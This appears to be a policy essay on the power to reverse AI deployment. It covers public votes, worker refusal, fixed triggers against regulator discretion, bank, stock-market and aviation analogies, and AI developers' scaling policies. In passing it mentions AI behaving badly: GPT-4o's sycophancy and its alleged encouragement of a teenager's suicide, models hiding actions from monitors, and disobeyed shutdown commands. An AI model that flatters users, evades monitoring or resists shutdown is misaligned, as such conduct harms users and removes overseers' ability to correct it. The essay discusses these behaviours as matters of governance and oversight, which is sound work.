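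An assembly could examine whether AI tutors had improved a town's schools, a question few voters have time to study. But someone else has to act on its answer. In 2019 President Emmanuel Macron of France promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate convention "without a filter". He then rejected some, and the government weakened many others. The members later gave the government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10.

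The work of Ireland's assembly had force because a referendum followed it. An assembly on AI would need something similar, or at least a requirement that the government answer its recommendations by a set date.

### Refusal by workers and users

Workers don't always need to wait for a vote, because many countries protect employees who refuse an immediately dangerous task. In the United States the leading case is *Whirlpool v. Marshall* (1980). A maintenance worker had fallen to his death through a wire screen above a factory floor, and less than two weeks later two colleagues refused an order to work on the screen. The company sent them home without pay for the rest of the shift and reprimanded them. The Supreme Court upheld a regulation that protects such a refusal if the worker reasonably fears death or serious injury, has no less drastic option and has no time to get help through normal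 channels.

In Ontario, the employer must investigate a refusal with the worker and a safety representative present. If the worker still has reasonable grounds to refuse, a government inspector decides. In the meantime, the employer may assign the job to someone else only after telling that person about the refusal and the reasons for it.

This right could cover a warehouse worker when a robot keeps swinging too close, but it fits most other harms from AI badly. A nurse who thinks a program is endangering patients is not usually in danger herself, and a translator who is losing her trade faces no physical danger.

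Collective refusal has a wider effect than individual refusal. Hollywood's screenwriters struck for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI, and won a contract that barred studios from requiring them to use it. In Germany, an employer needs the agreement of the works council, the elected body that represents employees, before it introduces technology that can monitor their behaviour or performance. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides. But the council's power has limits. In January 2024, a Hamburg court refused to let a works council halt the use of ChatGPT because staff were using their own accounts and the employer could not see what they did.

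Users have less power, because one person who cancels a subscription changes nothing. Each user may also wait for others to act, a problem known as the volunteer's dilemma. And someone whose bank or landlord uses AI to make decisions about them may have no subscription to cancel.

### The return of GPT-4o

In August 2025 users did force a frontier developer to reverse a decision, but they wanted a model restored, not withdrawn. OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August and the same day removed older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o, whose sycophantic update it had rolled back in April. Many subscribers protested, and some described losing GPT-4o as losing a friend. Within about a day Altman had promised to give paying users access to it again, and within a week they had it.

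OpenAI had removed GPT-4o to simplify its product, so the users who objected were not rejecting a safety finding. But they would probably have been just as attached to the model if the company had found it dangerous. Later that month, the parents of a 16-year-old who had killed himself sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged him. OpenAI denies responsibility. Whatever the courts decide, the people who campaigned for the model were happy with it, and anyone it had harmed was much less likely to join them.

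The campaigners may also have been few. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, after reporting that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure understates the model's popularity because non-paying users could not choose it. Still, a small, devoted group can evidently influence a company more than a large, indifferent one.

A public power to reverse AI deployment would have to distinguish a product's users from the rest of the public. Users voting alone would often keep a system that harms other people, but opening the vote to everyone might let people who had never needed the system take it away from those who did.

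### Slow procedures for slow harms

Public procedures are too slow for an emergency like the Hugging Face breach, since even a quick referendum takes months. But the changes that most concern the public, such as the loss of a profession or of human judgment in a court, take years. Waiting six months for a vote on such a change does little harm, as long as the organisation keeps enough experienced people to reverse it.

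Voters also know less about AI than developers or regulators do, so they shouldn't vote on whether a model can hide its actions from a monitor. This gap in knowledge matters less when the question is whether a human should decide someone's asylum claim, because the answer depends mainly on what people value. A citizens' assembly could study the evidence and publish its findings before a vote, though voters might ignore them.

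Campaign spending is harder to deal with. In 2020 Uber, Lyft and other app companies spent more than $200 million on Proposition 22, a California ballot measure that exempted them from treating their drivers as employees. Their opponents had about a tenth as much. The measure passed with nearly 59% of the vote, though nobody knows how many votes the spending changed. Frontier developers could easily afford a campaign of that size, and they could also advertise through the chatbot that people were voting on. Limits on campaign spending might help, although US constitutional law largely rules them out for ballot measures.

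A petition could avoid much of this by forcing a review without deciding its outcome. The European Union already has a version. If a million citizens from at least seven member states sign an initiative, the European Commission must explain what it will do in response, if anything. In 2017 more than a million people asked it to ban the weedkiller glyphosate. The Commission refused and renewed the chemical's licence, but for only five years. It also proposed a law, since adopted, that opened the industry's safety studies to the public.

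A similar petition about AI could require a regulator to examine a deployed system and publish its reasons for keeping or halting it. Users attached to a product could not keep it in use simply by outnumbering everyone else, and a company would gain less from an advertising campaign. The petitioners would still depend on the regulator's willingness to act. Their position would be stronger if permission to use the system lapsed unless the regulator finished its review by a set date.

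## The arguments for fixed triggers and for judgment

A petition that makes a regulator finish a review by a set date still leaves the regulator free to decide what the evidence means. A fixed trigger, written in advance along with the response it requires, would limit that freedom. Anyone who might hold the power to reverse AI deployment faces a choice between fixed triggers and discretion. Economists have debated a similar choice for decades, mostly over inflation and public spending.

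### Kydland and Prescott's flood plain

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) makes the best-known argument for rules. One of its examples is a flood plain where the government would prefer that nobody built houses. Once houses are there, it makes sense to protect them with dams and levees. If people expected no protection, they would build elsewhere. But they know the government will protect them, so they build on the plain and the government pays for the dams and levees. Economists call this time inconsistency, which means that the plan that is best at the outset is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out.

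The same thing can happen with AI. Suppose some hospitals could keep a backup for an AI system for $1 million. There is a one-in-ten chance that the system will prove dangerous, in which case leaving it on would do $50 million of harm to other people. Halting it would cost the hospitals $60 million without a backup and $5 million with one. If there is no backup, a regulator who waits for the danger to appear before deciding will leave the system on, because a halt would cost $60 million and prevent only $50 million of harm. The hospitals foresee this and don't buy the backup, so the expected loss is $5 million. If the regulator had to halt a dangerous system whatever the cost, the hospitals would buy the backup, and the expected loss, including the price of the backup, would be $1.5 million.

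Kydland and Prescott assume that officials share society's goals and know what their decisions will do, and the same is true of the regulator in this example. The problem arises because the hospitals' choice depends on what they expect the regulator to do, and they have already made it by the time the regulator decides. Hospitals won't pay for a backup just because an official might later choose to halt. This answers an old objection to rules. Fischer (1988) explains that discretion seemed superior until 1977 because an official who was free to choose could always do whatever a good rule would require.

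A company that holds the power to withdraw a dangerous model may also sincerely plan to use it, but find reasons to wait when the moment comes, because the lost revenue is certain and the harm is only probable. Anthropic's 2023 promise to halt dangerous work, which it loosened in February 2026, may be an example. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026), the company said that the policy environment had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth. Outsiders can't easily tell whether circumstances really had changed or the promise had become too expensive. This is one reason Kydland and Prescott prefer simple rules, which make it obvious when somebody departs from them.

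Another way to deal with the flood plain is to ban building there. A regulator could likewise require hospitals to keep a backup for the AI system. Halting the system would then cause little disruption, and the regulator would have less need to bind itself in advance.

### Predictability, speed and lobbying

If the triggers for a halt are fixed in advance, customers can prepare for one and developers can see which faults they must fix first. Fixed triggers can also require less than a total shutdown. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* points out that a rule can prescribe different responses to different circumstances, so a rule for AI could require throttling at one level of danger and suspension at another.

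A response written in advance also saves time, because nobody has to argue during the crisis about what to do. Danny Sawyer, a Google employee, signed the July 2026 statement on pacing AI even though he thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good. He preferred a planned approach to a panicked one, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. But a fixed trigger does not help people find out what has happened any faster. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI needed days to identify its own agents, and no rule about what to do next would have helped before then.

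Fixed triggers also offer some protection from lobbying. Before a trigger applies to anyone, companies don't know which of them it will affect, so they have some interest in a sensible rule. Once it applies to a company, that company has a great deal to gain from an exception. Kydland and Prescott suggest that new economic rules take effect only after two years, which would make it almost impossible to change them to suit the moment. But they would allow faster changes in an emergency, and a company facing a halt can usually claim there is one. Companies can also lobby earlier, while legislators are still deciding what counts as an incident.

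### Karnofsky's if-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky worked with the research organisation METR in 2023 to develop a form of fixed trigger for AI. He describes it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Under such a commitment, if a model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer will delay deployment or further development until certain protections are in place.

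His main example concerns weapons of mass destruction. The dangerous capability, which he calls a tripwire, is the ability to give someone without deep expertise a substantial chance of making and releasing such a weapon by advising them. He suggests that "substantial" could mean more than 10%, and imagines a person with a college education, about $50,000 and six months. A developer whose model crossed the tripwire could deploy it only in ways that reliably stopped determined users from getting this advice, and could store it only where terrorists were highly unlikely to steal it. A developer that couldn't meet these conditions should not even keep the model.

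The ideal test would give novices the model and see whether they succeeded in making a weapon, but that would be too dangerous. Researchers could instead ask them to do similar laboratory work with a harmless substitute, but that is slow and expensive. Most tests are simpler, such as a set of biology questions. If the model does badly on these, it probably can't replace an expert adviser, but a good score does not show that it can, because the model may have memorised similar questions. A model can also seem safe because the testers did not prompt it well or give it the right tools. Karnofsky therefore recommends a buffer, so that the commitment takes effect when tests suggest that the tripwire is near. Even with a fixed trigger, someone has to judge what the tests show.

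One attraction of if-then commitments is that people can support them without agreeing on when the danger will arrive. Those who expect it soon get protections soon, and those who think it will never come lose little except the cost of testing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes these commitments as a key part of developers' safety frameworks.

The frameworks are weaker on stopping. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies on whether they would pause development if their safeguards proved insufficient. The best four got 50%, and most of the others got 25% or less. Anthropic's framework at the time mentioned withdrawing a deployed model, but only as a last resort. xAI said only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable", which leaves the decision almost entirely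 to its discretion.

Karnofsky also accepted that a responsible developer might need an escape clause allowing it to abandon its commitments if a less careful rival was close to building a more capable model. This is understandable, but it would release the developer just when competition made a halt most expensive. He has since joined Anthropic and supported the 2026 revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy. His *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) explains that one original aim was to make developers work urgently on safeguards, and that this required only that falling short be embarrassing. Embarrassment may well speed up safety work before a release, but it is a much weaker reason to withdraw a product that is already earning money. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Karnofsky now considers the earlier strategy of specific commitments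 a mistake and prefers aspirational goals.

### What a written condition gets wrong

The people who write a trigger have to guess what the danger will look like. The AI Kill Switch Act may not cover even the Hugging Face breach, which was public before the bill's sponsors introduced it. Karnofsky himself warns that today's commitments may look irrelevant later, while risks nobody has thought of become more important.

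*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, imagines conditions for a pause that people might have written in 2020, such as an AI behaving deceptively. It argues that models have since met or nearly met all of them, so developers should pause now. Someone who favours discretion could reply that the conditions were badly chosen, since they would have halted models that most people have used without serious harm. But people may have become used to behaviour that would once have alarmed them, and a written condition at least helps them notice the change.

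A measured threshold also encourages gaming, which Anthropic gave as one reason for changing its policy. Reaching a higher threshold would have forced it to add very costly safeguards or even pause, so it had an incentive not to declare that it had reached one, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. A company can game a threshold without lying, by choosing an undemanding test or by continuing to ask for more evidence when the result is ambiguous.

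A rigid rule may also shut down a vital service. If a model that helps dispatch ambulances crosses a threshold during a hurricane, switching it off could kill more people than leaving it on for another day. Whoever writes the rule can add exceptions for cases like this, but they won't foresee every case, and companies can argue over each exception.

People using their judgment can also act before anything has gone wrong. At the end of November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training for its next flagship model by at least six weeks, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Anthropic wanted stronger safeguards first, and said it would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. No incident had caused the delay, so a trigger based on incidents would not have required it. But Anthropic only delayed training,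 and it alone will decide whether its safeguards are good enough.

### When bounded freedom is best

*Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) studies a person who wants to save but knows they will be tempted to spend. If temptation were the only problem, the person should fix their spending in advance. But they will also learn something later that nobody else can check, such as how badly they need the money that year. Without temptation, they should keep every option open so they can respond to what they learn. When both problems are present, it is often best to set a minimum amount to save and leave the person free to save more.

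The savings minimum works because temptation would lead someone with the greatest need to spend more than any real need could justify. The freedom to spend that much has no value. Someone with a moderate need may spend a bit too much, but their choice still responds to a real need. The stronger the temptation, the higher the minimum should be.

In the mathematical model, a simple minimum is the best arrangement only if greater needs don't become rarer too quickly. If temptation makes the person count future benefits at half their value, a need that is 1% greater can be at most about 3% less likely. If they count future benefits at 80% of their value, the limit is about 6%. Amador and colleagues show that many common distributions satisfy this condition, especially when temptation is mild. *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"* (Ambrus and Egorov, 2013) corrects two of the paper's other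 results and shows that the best arrangement can include a deliberately wasteful penalty, even for the person with the greatest need.

A developer deciding whether to halt its own model is in a similar position, because it is tempted to keep the model running and knows things about the evidence that outsiders can't check. The equivalent of minimum savings would be a minimum response. After a certain kind of warning, the developer would have to at least restrict the model, and could suspend or withdraw it if it thought the danger was greater. A government agency might have the opposite bias, because the public would blame it more for a disaster than for a needless shutdown. It would then make more sense to limit what the agency could do alone. It might, for instance, be allowed to throttle a model but need a court's approval to withdraw it.

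These results assume that whoever writes the rule knows how strong the temptation is and how likely each situation is. Nobody has good estimates of either for AI, so the theory supports a limit with some freedom within it but doesn't establish where the limit should be.

### A warning that is usually wrong

It is difficult to set the limit even when the evidence is fairly good. Suppose 1% of deployed systems are dangerous. A warning sign appears in 90% of the dangerous ones and 5% of the safe ones. Among 10,000 systems, the results would be:

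| | Warning | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Safe | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 systems with a warning, about 15%, are dangerous. Safe systems are so much more common than dangerous ones that even a 5% error rate produces far more false alarms than correct warnings.

Halting all 585 is still worthwhile if a halt would prevent the harm from a dangerous system and costs less than about 15% of that harm. Suppose a dangerous system would do $1 billion of damage and a halt costs $50 million. The 585 halts would cost about $29 billion and prevent $90 billion of damage, for a net saving of about $61 billion, even though more than five in six would prove unnecessary.

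The answer depends on the cost of a halt and the share of systems that are dangerous. If each halt cost $200 million, the halts would cost more than they saved, though a cheaper step such as throttling might still be worthwhile. If one system in 1,000 were dangerous instead of one in 100, a system that set off a warning would have less than a 2% chance of being dangerous. Regulators would probably know the share of dangerous systems even less precisely than the accuracy of the test.

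People may not put up with the rule for long, even if the numbers justify it. In this example, there is about a 43% chance that the first five halts would all be unnecessary. The companies would know exactly what they had lost. After a justified halt, the disaster would not happen, and the developer could say that it never would have. Legislators might repeal the rule or raise the threshold until it missed more dangerous systems. Operators might also start to ignore warnings. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that American tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false alarms.

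Publishing the expected number of false alarms before the rule took effect would help keep four needless halts out of five from looking like a breakdown. A second, independent test of the same accuracy would help more. If it also gave a warning, the chance of danger would rise from 15% to about 77%. If it gave no warning, the chance would fall to about 2%. A holder could therefore restrict a system after the first warning and suspend it only after the second. But two tests that rely on the same developer's logs are not independent, and even an independent second test would miss nine of the 90 dangerous systems that the first had caught.

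### Changes that never become incidents

More accurate warnings would not help with the gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because it can happen without any single event that looks like an emergency. Suppose a ministry replaces 8% of its remaining caseworkers with software every year. Nobody dies, and the software follows its instructions. After ten years the ministry has about 43% of its original caseworkers, and it may no longer be able to do the work without the software. Nothing in those ten years would have set off a trigger that required ten deaths, $100 million in damage or a disobeyed shutdown command.

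Karnofsky concedes that if-then commitments may not suit risks that build up through many smaller incidents, and thinks it may be better to watch for such problems and react to them. But an official who compares this year with last year will see little change, and has no particular reason to act now instead of next year. Each year of waiting also makes the deployment harder to reverse.

A trigger could instead measure how dependent an organisation had become on AI. Once a year, the ministry might have to process a week's claims without the software. If it failed, it would have to stop replacing staff with software until someone had reviewed the decision to do so. Someone would then have to check every year for dependence that was growing slowly. Inspectors would have to choose the date, because managers who knew it in advance could bring back retired caseworkers for the week.

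Such a test would still cover only one organisation. Even if every ministry passed its test, people could lose influence over the economy as a whole. There is no agreed measure of that wider influence, so for now someone would have to judge it.

### Review triggers and public overrides

A trigger can compel a review instead of an immediate halt, after which the holder decides what to do. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes something like this for a hypothetical US government project to build AI that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive tasks. Staff would have to report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever they scaled up computing by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a capability on a prepared list. The threshold for reporting a capability would be well below the one for a pause, so the leaders would have time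 to think.

A report can reach a country's leaders quickly. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a channel that US agencies set up in 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president and other top officials. In its first year, the channel cut the time a warning took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

False alarms do much less harm under a review trigger, because 585 reviews are less disruptive than 585 halts. But the system keeps running during the review, the developer can ask for more time, and whoever holds the power to reverse the deployment must still decide at the end whether to order a disruptive halt. A deadline would help, especially if the system had to stop when the reviewers missed it.

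The other possibility is to halt the system at once unless a named official publicly overrides the trigger. An official who is afraid of a powerful company could then no longer help it by doing nothing, and would have to sign a public override to keep the system running. The ambulance service in the hurricane could keep its software, as long as the official was available within minutes to override the halt.

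*Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification* (Halac and Yared, 2016) provides some theoretical support for this. It studies a biased but well-informed decision-maker, as Amador and colleagues do, and adds the possibility of checking what that person says. If checks are cheap enough, the best rule lets the decision-maker act freely up to a limit and exceed it only after a check shows that the case justifies it. If checks are more expensive, a different rule may be better. Germany's fiscal rule has a similar escape clause. The government may exceed the limit in a natural disaster or an unusual emergency outside its control, but parliament must approve both the breach and a plan to reduce the excess. *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements* (Beshkar and Bond, 2017) describes how trade agreements also let governments set tariffs freely below a cap and require them to prove special circumstances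 before exceeding it.

Rules for AI could require an official to obtain an independent check before overriding a halt. In the earlier example, a clean second test would reduce the chance of danger to about 2% and give the official a defensible reason to let the system run. Without that requirement, overrides could become routine, particularly after several false alarms.

Publicity also has drawbacks. The evidence may include a security flaw that attackers could use, so the official might have to publish the decision and a general reason but show the details only to a court or a legislative committee. Some officials may also refuse to sign an override even when they should, because they will get the blame if people are hurt, while few people will remember who failed to override a needless halt.

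Whether a trigger should halt the deployment first or only start a review depends on how quickly the harm would spread and how disruptive a halt would be. The halt should come first when AI agents are attacking other companies' networks. A review is enough when a ministry is losing its caseworkers, provided it stops dismissing them during the review.

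## How fixed triggers have worked when they were met

A fixed trigger only helps if somebody acts once its condition is met. Banks, stock exchanges and airlines have all operated under such triggers. More recently, two AI developers have set thresholds for themselves and had to decide what to do as their models approached those limits.

### Prompt corrective action in American banking

Until 1991, US regulators decided case by case how to handle weak banks, and they usually preferred to work informally with the banks' managers. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 72 cases of banks struggling to meet minimum capital standards. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (1991) reports that in about half of them, supervision had neither raised the bank's capital nor corrected the cause of the shortage. GAO concluded that regulators could and should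 have acted more strongly in 37 cases. It recommended a "tripwire system" that would tie prompt and forceful action to specific unsafe practices.

Congress created a tripwire later that year, but tied it mainly to capital, the amount by which a bank's assets exceed its debts. Capital absorbs losses before they reach depositors or the federal fund that insures them. The rule, known as prompt corrective action, uses three main ratios. Two compare a bank's total capital and its core capital (mostly shareholders' equity) with its assets, weighted by risk. The third compares core capital with assets without the weighting. These were the thresholds during the 2008 financial crisis:

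| Category | Total capital, core capital and unweighted ratios | Required response |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | At least 10%, 6% and 5% | None |
| Adequately capitalised | At least 8%, 4% and 4% | No recovery plan |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8%, 4% or 4% | The bank must carry out a plan to restore its capital |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6%, 3% or 3% | Stricter measures, which may include replacing managers |
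| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less | The regulator must generally close the bank within 90 days |

Fixed capital triggers were meant to get a failing bank closed while it still had some capital, so that the insurance fund would lose little. Between January 2006 and September 2010, 569 banks fell into the bottom three capital categories. According to GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011), 270 of them failed and another 46 dissolved at little or no cost to the fund. At the end of the period, 223 were still undercapitalised or on the regulators' list of problem banks, and only 30 had recovered. All 270 failures cost the fund money, with a median loss of 27.7% of the bank's assets.

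A review by the Federal Reserve's inspector general (Federal Reserve OIG, 2011) and its counterparts at other agencies concluded that regulators had applied the rule appropriately. It attributed the poor results to the sudden downturn and to the rule's reliance on capital.

Capital is a late signal because it falls only when a bank records its losses. Bad loans, weak earnings and poor management usually show up earlier. Nearly half of the 270 banks failed after being undercapitalised for two quarters or less, and another 25 banks failed without ever setting off the trigger. GAO found that measures of loan quality and ready cash helped predict failure, and were better at identifying the banks that the capital trigger had missed. *Fixing prompt corrective action* (Kupiec, 2016) recommends one such early warning that compares a bank's troubled assets with the funds it has to cover them.

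Supervisors noticed these signs without a rule, but often didn't use their discretion to act on them early. More than 80% of the failed banks had been on a watch list, on average for more than a year. The fixed trigger was late, but the law also let regulators act before capital fell. In many cases they did nothing, or acted only days before the bank failed or hit the trigger.

The rule's effect is harder to measure. Failed banks that had gone through prompt corrective action lost about the same share of their assets as failed banks that hadn't, but the comparison is rough because the banks that hadn't were generally larger. The rule may also have helped before any bank triggered it. Raj Aggarwal and Kevin Jacques found in 2001 that banks had raised their capital ratios in response to the new law without taking on more credit risk.

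GAO recommended in 2011 that bank regulators consider adding earlier triggers. Yet Silicon Valley Bank counted as well capitalised shortly before it collapsed in March 2023, because its capital ratios left out large losses on bonds it had not sold. An AI trigger based on deaths or economic damage, like one in the AI Kill Switch Act, would have a similar weakness, since much of the harm would already have happened by the time it applied.

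### China's four-day circuit breaker

Stock markets can fall within minutes. After China's main share index, the CSI 300, lost 45% between June and August 2015, the country's securities regulator introduced a market-wide circuit breaker, which would halt trading without anyone having to decide whether a particular move was serious enough. From 1 January 2016, a 5% move in the index from the previous day's close, up or down, would stop trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move would end trading for the day.

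Jian, Zhu and colleagues report in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers* that the index was down 5% by 1:12 p.m. on 4 January, the first trading day. Trading resumed 15 minutes later, and the fall reached 7% in less than seven minutes. On 7 January the index hit the 5% limit at 9:42 a.m., twelve minutes after the market opened, and the 7% limit at 9:58, about a minute after trading resumed.

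By then, share prices had fallen 12% in Shanghai and 15% in Shenzhen since the end of December, according to BOFIT (2016), the Bank of Finland's research institute for emerging economies. The regulator suspended the circuit breaker that evening. Its spokesman denied that the rule was the main reason for the slump but admitted that its "negative effect" had "outweighed its positive effect", according to Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016).

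The rule may have sped up the selling it was meant to calm, which economists call the magnet effect. When the market looks likely to close, investors who might have sold tomorrow sell today, and if many do this they push the index towards the limit.

Jian and colleagues looked for the effect in second-by-second prices of stock index futures, contracts on the future level of an index. As the index neared a limit, the futures were no more likely to fall than before, and their ordinary volatility stayed about the same. But sudden price jumps, especially downward ones, became more likely. This link did not appear in a comparison period without the circuit breaker. Demand to trade also rose near the limit, but the supply of orders to meet it did not.

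*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model in which volatility rises sharply as the market nears the limit that triggers a halt, and reports market data that fit this prediction. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* (Kim, Suardi and Zhao) finds that the Chinese halts delayed the market's adjustment to new information and added to volatility. Other research on the same episode found no magnet effect, in which prices are drawn toward the limit as they near it.

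The evidence comes from only two bad days, and investors had other reasons to sell. Jian and colleagues say there was no major economic news in the period, but the currency was weakening and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to end. The rule probably made the falls worse without causing them.

The two limits were also close together. After a 5% fall paused trading, a further fall of two percentage points would close the market for the day, so investors had good reason to rush to sell when trading resumed. The American circuit breaker has limits of 7%, 13% and 20%, and only the last ends the day's trading. It halted trading four times in March 2020, but the index never reached the second limit, and regulators kept the system. Hui Chen, one of the economists behind the 2024 model, nevertheless questioned whether so many pauses had been necessary, according to MIT Sloan.

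A published threshold for withdrawing an AI model could cause a similar rush. As the model approached it, attackers might use the model as much as they could, and if its parameters were public, people might download copies before hosting sites removed them. A halt without notice would prevent some of this, but it would leave hospitals and other customers no time to prepare.

### Pilots who land anyway

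Stock exchange computers apply circuit breakers automatically, but airline pilots can ignore a trigger. Airlines typically require an aircraft to be stable by 1,000 feet above the ground in cloud, or 500 feet in clear weather. Being stable means, among other things, being on the right path at the right speed, with wheels and flaps set for landing. If the aircraft isn't stable by then, the pilots must go around, which means abandoning the landing, climbing away and trying again.

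Most airline policies require pilots to abandon a landing, or "go around", if the aircraft breaks even one of the limits for a stable approach, but pilots rarely do. *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017), a report for the non-profit Flight Safety Foundation, found that about 3% of unstable approaches lead to a go-around. Unstable approaches make up 3.5% to 4% of the total, so 100,000 approaches would include up to 4,000 unstable ones, and pilots would abandon about 120 of those. The exact rate is uncertain because some airlines' monitoring flags an approach only if the aircraft breaks more than one limit, but organisations that track compliance privately gave similar figures of 3% to 5%.

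About 65% of aviation accidents happen during approach and landing, and one analysis concluded that going around would have prevented more than 80% of those. That figure may be too high, because the right decision is easier to identify after an accident than before one. Just over half of the aircraft that ran off the runway on landing had made a fully stable approach, so a rule requiring pilots to go around when an approach is unstable would not have applied to them.

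To find out why pilots disregard the rule, researchers surveyed 2,340 of them. Pilots who had both gone around and landed from an unstable approach in the last five years were randomly assigned to recall one or the other. On a six-point scale, those recalling a go-around rated the instability as much riskier and harder to manage (4.2 on average) than those recalling a landing (2.4). The pilots who landed were also less likely to have discussed the problem with the rest of the crew. The respondents were volunteers relying on memory, and a pilot who landed safely may remember less danger than there was.

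About 45% of the pilots who recalled landing from an unstable approach said their company reprimanded people for doing so, and only 4% said it reprimanded people for going around. Pilots therefore had little reason to fear obeying the rule. But pilots who had gone around gave nearly the same answers, so reprimands do not explain why some pilots obeyed and others did not. They may still help explain why so few obeyed overall.

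Most of the landings were uneventful, and each uneventful one probably made the rule seem less necessary, much as repeated false alarms can weaken support for an AI trigger. Yet the pilots who had landed tended to agree afterwards that they should have decided differently. Someone else needs to enforce a rule that people endorse on reflection but break under pressure.

Airline managers did little of that. Blajev and Curtis describe them as generally disengaged from the problem and say they tended to see little risk in it. The researchers' survey of managers drew 880 website visits but only 164 completed responses. Pilots completed their survey at a higher rate, even though it was much longer.

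Pilots also reasonably objected that the rule's criteria were unrealistic. Going around has its own risks, and crews reported that about one in ten go-arounds had a potentially hazardous result, such as exceeding one of the aircraft's performance limits. Blajev and Curtis therefore recommend revising the criteria so that pilots no longer have to abandon approaches that pose very little risk. They also want airlines to set compliance targets, install automatic alerts where they can, and follow up every unstable landing without punishing the crew. A couple of airlines reported compliance close to 100%, so the usual 3% isn't inevitable.

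### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic wrote its trigger before the danger existed, in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. The policy set out AI Safety Levels, each a package of safeguards for models above a certain capability. When Anthropic announced the policy, it said the system "implicitly requires" a temporary pause in training. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, which Anthropic wrote for the British government, used stronger language, describing a commitment to pause scaling or delay deploying new models whenever the company could not comply with the safety procedures for the relevant level. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still included a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

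In May 2025 Anthropic activated its policy's third level of safeguards, which are mainly meant to stop people with modest resources from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) says that the need to comply with the policy led it to develop better classifiers for blocking dangerous content. The safeguards were ready in time, so the company never had to pause.

Anthropic had left the fourth and fifth levels of its earlier policy largely undefined, and it replaced the policy before reaching them. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 24 February, separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it can't commit to the industry-wide recommendations on its own. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap contains public goals on which it will grade itself, but which it says are not hard commitments.

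A conditional promise to delay remains for "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines for now as those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. It applies in two situations:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends if Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
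- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

Neither promise applies in the situation that seems most likely, where several companies are closely matched and some are careless. Anthropic itself would judge which situation it was in, and it admits that it will often lack the information to tell.

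Besides the political climate, the company cited problems with the thresholds themselves, which it said had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but this wasn't enough to show whether the risk was high or low. The company also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

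Some of the safeguards might also have been impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic also argues that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company told Business Insider "heightened competition" had also influenced the decision.

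Many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely consider this a broken promise, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi. Some conclude that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. Many now expect Anthropic to make some effort on safety, but not enough to interfere much with its business.

The critics are right that the company removed the promise when keeping it began to look like a disadvantage, which is the time inconsistency that Kydland and Prescott describe. Anthropic's argument about careless rivals has some force, but it was not new. The company says it recognised from the start that it probably couldn't provide the later safeguards alone, and had hoped that governments would be helping by then. In its defence, it changed the policy openly and before any model had clearly crossed a threshold that would have required a pause.

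The policy remains easy to change. The chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to help govern the company. The July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions since February. Anthropic voluntarily delayed training its next flagship model in November.

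### OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI is the only frontier developer that has publicly placed a model at the highest risk level in its own framework. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working exploits for them. A model also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal.

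The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a model that reaches the Critical level until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. Unlike the High level below it, the Critical level requires safeguards during development as well as before release. The framework does not prohibit the company from releasing a Critical model.

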